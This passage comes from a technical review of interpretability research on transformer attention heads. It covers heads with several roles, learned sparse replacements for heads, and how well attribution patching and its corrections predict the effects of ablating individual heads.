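The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours, and few examples fell outside these three. The simple descriptions still miss details, such as that the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 and then stops. This was not visible in the attention patterns or in an analysis of single examples. Removing the head would presumably disturb all three behaviours, but an experiment on line breaks could detect only one of these effects.

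*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier inspection of GPT-2 that failed to interpret more than 90% of its heads. This doesn't show how many heads have several roles, because a head that nobody can interpret may have only one. The paper also cites successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also complete acronyms and copy tokens. Luger and colleagues found their example without much searching and expect to find more.

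A head with several roles need not be in superposition. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to three unrelated things, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. A GPT-2 head can write in 64 dimensions, so it can keep three behaviours in three separate directions, and a later component can read any of them from this head alone. Ablating such a head removes several independent units at once. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the head they studied is of this kind.

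A head can also seem to have several roles when it has only one. Another head in Haiku 3.5 was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but its strongest examples on ordinary text included sentiment labels and dialogue, and no multiple-choice questions. Different features (directions in the residual stream that stand for properties of the text) were active in each case. However, the head's key weights map the "correct answer" feature close to others that mark content as relevant, although these features are nearly at right angles in the stream. Luger and colleagues guess that the head has one general job, which is to find the content that the model is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they have no description precise enough to check against every example.

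A third head shows that a good result on constructed sentences may not hold on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the wrong city than to any of the correct ones. On ordinary text, many of the head's examples didn't fit this pattern, and some weren't about places.

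### Looking for better units

If heads are the wrong units, an algorithm may be able to find better ones. The simplest approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer. The autoencoder approximates each output vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Since the layer's output is a sum over heads, so is the input to each learned feature. We can therefore divide that input into contributions from each head, just as direct logit attribution divides a logit.

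Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues find in *Progress on Attention* that most such features make sense to a human reader and that some correspond to induction. Different heads contribute to the same feature on different prompts, and the features don't explain why the heads attend where they do.

Jermyn and colleagues also tested directly whether features belong to single heads. They trained a replacement with 100,000 features for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature had its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, which determined where its information went. They trained a second version in which every feature had to use the pattern of one head. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also linked unrelated tokens more often.

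This is probably the best evidence that behaviours in real models cross the boundaries between heads, but the comparison favoured features that can mix heads. A feature tied to one head is a special case of these, so with perfect training the mixed version can't do worse. Only the size of the gap between the two counts as evidence, and Jermyn and colleagues call it a moderate update towards superposition.

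Layers may be no more natural a unit than heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the values of the heads in layers 4 and 10 together. It needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They chose these layers because both contained clear induction heads, so the reduction may be smaller for other layers.

He and colleagues go further and replace the attention patterns as well. Their method, low-rank sparse attention, trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the output of one ordinary attention layer. Each small head reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction, and only those with the largest activations contribute at a given token:

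| Model | Original heads per layer | Learned heads per layer | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

Some of the learned heads are very specific. When Llama processes "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

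About 25% of the learned heads correspond to more than one original head. For example, a learned head for induction on the word "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. Both are induction heads themselves, so this looks more like two heads doing the same job than like a job that can't be seen in either head alone. The percentage also depends on the method. Luger and colleagues point out that learned heads that write only one direction split a broad behaviour such as copying into many pieces, so the 25% is a share of those pieces, not of behaviours.

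The replacement is only approximate, and it has eight times as many parameters as the original layer. Most of the learned heads are inactive, and groups of them share queries and keys, so they aren't fully independent. He and colleagues also report that their method's errors resemble those of sparse autoencoders, both in the tokens they affect and in the direction they point. Both methods may therefore be missing the same part of what attention does. Early attempts failed to find learned heads that compose through queries or keys, as induction heads do.

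Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they had found significant evidence of superposition across heads in real models. Luger and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, wrote in May 2026 that they suspected it but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements are compatible because sharing heads improves the fit across thousands of features, but nobody has yet shown a particular behaviour that can be understood only by viewing several heads together.

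### Dividing one link among heads

A more modest approach keeps the original heads and asks how much each one contributes to a particular step. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this for links between features. Suppose a feature with direction $v_s$ is active with strength $z_s$ at position $j$, and it influences a feature in the next layer with direction $v_t$ and strength $z_t$ at position $i$. The part of this influence that passes through attention is a sum over the heads of one layer:

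$$\sum_h z_s\, z_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, a^h_{ij}$$

Each term is one head's share, which is large only if the head attends from $i$ to $j$ and also turns the source feature into a vector that points along the target feature. This division treats attention patterns as fixed. To explain the patterns, Kamath and colleagues split each attention score into products of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, much like the four-term expansion of a score that contains earlier heads' outputs.

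Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" when it reaches "Aunt" again. To stop the model from saying "Sally", they suppressed a feature for names of aunts and uncles in the keys of the heads with the largest shares in this completion. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate, so the larger count would overstate how many heads produce "Sally" in the normal run.

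Other behaviours depend on fewer heads. When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits and others attend to it if the colour doesn't. Scaling the output of just one of these heads flipped the answer between yes and no, though a scaled output may be stronger than anything the head normally produces. The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so studying them only on questions about fruit would have led to too narrow a description of what they do.

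In these analyses, error terms stand for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, and they can hide whole steps in the model's computation. Using a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues showed that the model attends to the option marked as correct. They couldn't work out how it had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

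### Grouping heads that act together

Instead of splitting heads, one can also put them into groups. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, looks for heads that focus on the same texts and then checks whether removing the group does more damage than removing random heads:

1. On each of 2,000 texts, record the largest attention weight that each head gives to any token.
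2. Mark a head as "on" for a text if this weight is above the head's own median, so every head is on for half of the texts.
3. Estimate how strongly each pair of heads switches on together, holding the other heads fixed, and cluster the heads by the strength of these links.
4. Zero the outputs of one promising group and compare the damage with that from five random groups of the same size.

Xu applied this to two ordinary models and to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many alternative MLPs. The induction texts were artificial.

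| Model and text | Heads in group | Change in loss | Average for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, induction | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, induction | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, other natural text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

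The first four rows, which Xu counts as passes (one of them weak), deserve more caution. On the induction texts, OLMo got only 1% of the answers right before any removal, so the result is little evidence of how a model performs induction. The two natural-text groups lie in the first few layers, but their random controls apparently came from the whole model, and zeroing early heads tends to disturb everything after them. In the two tests with controls from the same layers, the damage was only about two standard deviations above the average for five random groups.

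In Pythia on natural text, removing the group lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign that later parts of the model partly rebuild the missing output. But the loss depends only on how the right token's logit compares with the others, so the overall level of the logits must have fallen by about 2.95 too. Much of the drop may be a shift that all tokens share, which has no effect on predictions. The group does seem to matter, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the drop in the logit overstates how much.

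Clustering OLMoE's heads over all the natural texts together found no structure, so Xu then sorted the texts by which experts they used and clustered the heads within each set. In one of the four sets, the clusters matched known types of head better than in any of ten random divisions of the texts. Yet removing the best cluster improved the model's predictions, especially on texts outside that set. Heads can evidently act together without doing anything useful together, for instance because they respond to the same input.

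A clear attention pattern doesn't prove that a head has a function. Xu followed heads through training and found that, at one checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp pattern but removing them had no detectable effect. Xu also found that removing the heads that later attended to the first token damaged the model about 2 billion training tokens before that pattern appeared.

### Heads that fit one description

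However, a few heads do look like real units. The best-documented is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, where McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

For each token the head attends to, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They also replaced the contributions of all attended tokens with averages, except for the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. With $D_{\text{kept}}$ for the change in the model's predictions after this partial removal, and $D_{\text{all}}$ for the change after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, the share explained is

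$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

where both changes are average KL divergences. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only where it attends preserved 95.2%. The description is therefore less complete about the head's output than about its attention. It works best where the head matters most, covering 88.1% of the effect in the 1% of cases where ablation changed the predictions most. It also leaves out when, and how strongly, the head suppresses a given token.

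For induction heads, the evidence is less exact but comes from more models. Luger and colleagues call them a clean case and show that the description covers more than literal repetition. One head in Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the two words rhyme, and then copies the line break. The matching is looser than in ordinary induction, but the copying is the same. Jermyn and colleagues likewise found that their induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, even though the method let the features combine any heads in the layer.

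A head that has only one job may share that job with other heads. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small also suppresses copies, and large models contain many induction heads. A single description of a head can therefore be accurate even if removing the head changes very little.

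## Can the effect be predicted without removing the head?

Each removal needs its own run of the model on every text. This takes a lot of computation in a large model, especially when researchers test a component separately at each token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion MLP neurons to test on a single text of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Researchers therefore often predict every component's effect from a few ordinary runs and then remove only the components that look important. They can check these predictions against real ablations.

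### Direct effects and gradients

The simplest forecast is that removing a head takes away its direct effect, which is right only if nothing later responds.

Attribution patching allows for a response by using the gradient of the score. With $F$ for the score, $o_h$ for the head's normal output and $o_h'$ for its replacement, the predicted change is

$$\widehat{\Delta}_h = (o_h' - o_h) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial o_h}$$

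The gradient measures how much the score would change if the head's output changed very slightly, counting every route through later heads, MLPs and norms. One backward pass computes it for all heads at once. If the replacement output comes from a second text, the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. The predicted effect is exact if the score is a linear function of the head's output. Otherwise it is a linear approximation based on the slope at the normal output.

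The earlier example of two heads and a final norm shows how the forecasts differ. The rough rule given there for small outputs was in fact a gradient estimate:

| Removed | Forecast from direct effects | Forecast from the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1.92 | −2.49 |
| B | −2 | +0.64 | +1.07 |
| A and B | −5 | −1.28 | −3.57 |

The gradient estimate gets the sign right for B because it takes the norm into account. It does badly when both heads are removed, because its prediction for two heads in the same layer is always the sum of the two single-head predictions, so it can't predict an interaction between them.

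### Flat softmaxes and cancelling effects

Softmax can cause much larger errors. Suppose a late head in the Mary and John task attends only to the two names, and adds 3 times its weight on "Mary" to the logit difference. With $g$ for the gap between the two attention scores, the weight on "Mary" is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

In the normal run the gap is 8, so the weight is 0.9997. An earlier head supplies 10 of that gap, and removing it leaves a gap of −2. The slope of the softmax at the normal value is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts that the logit difference will change by −10 × 0.0003 × 3, or about −0.01. Removing the head actually lowers the weight to 0.12, which reduces the logit difference by 2.64.

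The forecast can also overestimate the effect. If the gap were 0 in the normal run, the slope would be 0.25 and the forecast −7.5, but the real change would be −1.5 because the weight can only fall from 0.5 to 0. Kramár and colleagues worry less about overestimates, because a researcher who goes on to remove the top-ranked components will discover the error. Components with forecasts near zero aren't removed, so an underestimate there would be missed.

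The fix for the flat softmax is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key, and use the gradient only for what comes after. In the example, applying this to the late head's query gives the correct −2.64. But the correction covers only a head's own queries and keys. The earlier head's output reaches the softmax from another layer, so an estimate of the effect of removing that head still relies on the softmax's flat slope.

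The other common cause of missed components is cancellation. Suppose removing a head directly lowers the logit difference by 2 and later components restore 1.8, for a total drop of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the recovery by just 10%, the predicted drop is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair produces this kind of cancellation, so a small error in the estimated recovery can make the prediction badly wrong for a strongly repaired head.

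Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. When the blocked layer is the one that compensates, the estimate is the direct effect of 2. In a 24-layer model where one layer did all the compensating, the average would be about 0.11. That is only half the true effect but five times the original estimate, and it may be enough to get the head noticed. GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer and loses the sign of the effect. Of the three MLP neurons that it helped most in one test, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if cancellation had hidden them, while the third had no direct effect.

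AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each head's query, key, value and output at each position as separate components. They replaced each component's activation with its value on a second text and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct token. Then they counted how many runs it would take to find the components with the largest true effects if they checked components in order of predicted effect. Plain attribution patching did better than the other shortcuts they tried, such as replacing random groups of components, and AtP\* did better than plain attribution patching. On the attention components of Pythia-12B, in a text about cities and their countries, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

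These tests are about finding important components. Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence on how closely the predicted effect sizes match the real ones.

### How far off is the estimate?

The error comes from the way the score curves between the head's normal output and its replacement. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as

$$\Delta_h - \widehat{\Delta}_h = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = o_h' - o_h$$

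where $\Delta_h$ is the true effect and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the head's output. The interaction between two heads of one layer depends on the same kind of curvature. An extra backward pass gives the first term without any ablation. Dividing its size by the size of the forecast gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means that the curvature could change the forecast's size or even its sign.

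In the softmax example the reliability score is 5, a clear sign that the forecast is unreliable. Adding the curvature term only moves the forecast from −0.01 to −0.06, because the softmax is so flat at the starting point that its curvature is tiny too. Splitting the change into five steps, and recomputing the slope and curvature at each, gives −2.85, which is close to the true −2.64. Zhang and Wang use the same method and report that five steps lowered the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested models from five families, with up to 9 billion parameters.

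Zhang and Wang found that inspecting an MLP neuron on its own doesn't show whether the forecast of its effect is unreliable. The curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the forecasts with the neuron's own curvature made them worse. The main source of error is therefore how the rest of the network responds. This fits Baroni and colleagues' finding that gradient estimates were no more accurate in a GPT-2 without layer norm, since the later softmaxes and MLPs were still there.

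### Heads that share a job

A gradient near zero can also be correct. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If a researcher suppresses the attention score of either of the first two tokens, softmax moves the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Only suppressing both changes it. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. With $s_j$ for the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ for the effect of that weight on the score, the gradient with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

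$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

It vanishes when all the tokens with substantial weight are equally useful. In the saturated softmax, it vanished because one token had nearly all the weight, and the forecast was wrong about a single removal. When the tokens are equally useful, the forecast is right about a single removal but misleading about the joint removal.

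Edin and colleagues want a gradient that reflects joint removals, so they change the backward pass in three ways:

- They flatten the softmax, so that more tokens count in the sum and the differences no longer all vanish.
- They treat the scale of each layer norm as a constant.
- They divide the gradient by two where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the component. If an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero therefore costs 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts 360.

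The halving is crude for a single head, whose output may affect queries much more than keys, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge this.

They tested the flattened softmax on cases that met their definition of attention self-repair. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, suppressing the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the modified gradient came closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient did. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

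The complete method also did well at finding circuits. Its average score on the MIB benchmark, over four models and several tasks, was 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary gradients. This score measures how well the selected connections perform when the rest of the model is ablated. For Qwen-2.5 on the Mary and John task, the modified gradient scored 2.02, while actually patching each connection in turn scored 1.21. A method can therefore choose better circuits than exact single measurements do, so a high score is no evidence that it predicts what removing one head will do.

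In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradients with removals in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers of four heads. For each head and MLP, Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to its weights and the accuracy lost when its output was replaced with an average. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Among the ten sorting models, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

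Much of the disagreement in sorting came from components with large gradients whose removal did little. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing a model's whole set of them lowered it by 43.8. This joint drop should be compared with the sum of the single drops, which for a set of two would make the ratio about 7. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure comes from dividing by the average single drop. The interaction is large either way. The gradients overstated the effect of removing a single component, but correctly indicated that the model's accuracy depended on the group.

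This is weaker evidence about attribution patching than it may seem, because Ye measures sensitivity to small changes in a component's weights, which doesn't involve the replacement. Ye made a preliminary comparison between this measure and activation patching in only one model, where the rank correlation was −0.445.

Attribution patching, like single ablation, misses a backup head that does nothing in the normal run. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, attribution patching scored 0.65 at separating the documented backup name movers from other heads, where guessing gives 0.5, and AtP\* scored 0.67. Ranking heads by how much their AtP\* estimates changed when the name movers were removed raised the score to 0.94. Gradients can therefore help to find backup heads, but only after someone has removed the heads that those backups replace.

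### Large direct contributions

Direct contributions remain popular for ranking heads because they need no gradients. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) used them to study a 12-layer DeBERTa-based classifier that detects prompt injection (text written to hijack a language model's instructions). Their influence score multiplies three quantities: the head's direct contribution to the classification, the head's share of its layer's output, and the layer's share of the changes to the residual stream.

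To test the score, they removed the six top-ranked heads together and measured performance on 30,000 prompts. F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was about 0.91 before the removal. It fell by 0.014 when they ranked heads by their scores on correctly detected attacks, and by 0.009 when they used scores on correctly accepted harmless prompts. When they ranked heads by direct contribution alone, the drops were 0.009 and 0.015, so the two extra factors brought no clear benefit.

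Bouger and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the heads have a causal role, and suggest that other parts of the model compensate when the heads are removed. The drops are small for six heads that supposedly dominate the decision, and without a comparison with six random heads, it is hard to say whether they are unusual. The researchers also didn't compare each head's score with the effect of removing that head, so the experiment can't show whether removing higher-scoring heads has a larger effect.

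*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares two groups of heads that contributed strongly to the right answer's logit when models answered questions about a fact hidden in a long text. The first group copied mostly from the place where the fact stood, and replacing these heads' outputs with averages sharply reduced the quality of the answers. The control group's contributions came mostly from elsewhere in the text, and replacing up to 50 of these heads did no more damage than replacing random heads. On this task, the size of a head's direct contribution therefore predicted the effect of replacing it poorly, while where the head copied from predicted it much better. However, the quality score compares the wording of answers, so it could miss a drop in the logit too small to change the text.

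### Rank, size and average

A method can rank heads correctly and still get the size of every effect wrong. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every prediction is 90% too low, but the ranking is perfect. An ordinary correlation is also perfect, because multiplying every prediction by the same factor doesn't change it. *RelP* (2025) reports such correlations between predicted effects and activation patching results on the Mary and John task in eight models. A method with modified propagation rules usually correlated better with activation patching than attribution patching did. These results are for the outputs of whole layers, and they are stronger evidence about the pattern of effects than about their size.

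In a small example on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error, and that each component's error tended to have a similar size and sign on different texts. Averaging over more texts doesn't remove such an error. If attribution patching underestimates a head's effect by 0.5 on every text, the average is also 0.5 too low.

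However, a stable error is easy to correct. For the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues measured some real effects on a few calibration texts, then added each head's average error on those texts to its forecasts for new ones. When the models completed facts, this lowered the error in the predicted average effects by 75% to 79%, although the calibration covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the measured effects directly as forecasts gave at least 5.8 times as much error as using them to correct the gradient-based forecasts, so the gradients contained useful information.

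The correction can make forecasts worse. On the Mary and John task, it raised the forecast error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, probably because the calibration had measured heads mainly on texts where their forecast effects were large. It brought no clear gain on subject-verb agreement. More accurate forecast sizes also didn't reliably improve the list of the ten most important heads.

A head's effect is harder to predict on individual texts than on average. If a forecast is 0.5 too high on half of the texts and 0.5 too low on the rest, it is accurate on average but wrong on every text. A fixed correction can't reduce these errors, so Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which heads would have large errors and measured those heads directly. With 16 measurements per text on Qwen3-8B, this gave 12% less error on the Mary and John task than measuring the heads with the largest forecasts, but 20% more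 on facts. Self-repair is also hard to forecast because it varies from token to token.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the size of its average effect, but they rank components by the average size of their predicted effects. If a head raises the score by 1 on half of the texts and lowers it by 1 on the others, its true importance by this definition is 0, but its estimated importance would be 1 even if the effect on every text were predicted perfectly.

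### Which heads have predictable effects?

Forecasts should be most accurate for heads near the end of the model, because little comes after them that could respond to the removal. The available evidence doesn't settle whether they are. In Ye's sorting models, gradients overestimated the importance of heads in the second layer and underestimated that of heads in the last. But the gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so this pattern may come from the measure rather than the heads.

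*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. For some changes to the input, attribution patching predicted the effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, so good agreement in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. These were effects of whole layers, and there seems to be no comparable breakdown by depth for single heads in ordinary language models.

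Forecasts should be more accurate for smaller changes, because the leading error term is quadratic in $\delta$, the difference between a head's output and its replacement. Halving $\delta$ halves the forecast but cuts that error term to a quarter. Swapping one name should therefore give better forecasts than replacing a head's output with zeros, if the zeros are further from the normal output. Kramár and colleagues expect their method to work for zero and mean ablation too, but they didn't test this. They also expect gradients to work better for single heads and neurons than for whole layers, whose removal changes much more at once.

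Most of these comparisons use narrow tasks with matched pairs of sentences. Kramár and colleagues also tried one pair of unrelated passages from The Pile and found attribution patching only somewhat less effective at finding the important components. One pair is very little evidence about general text, and the test covered how components rank, not the size of their effects. The main large comparison of effect sizes on ordinary text is still Rushing and Nanda's, which used direct effects. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for gradient-based predictions, head by head and token by token.
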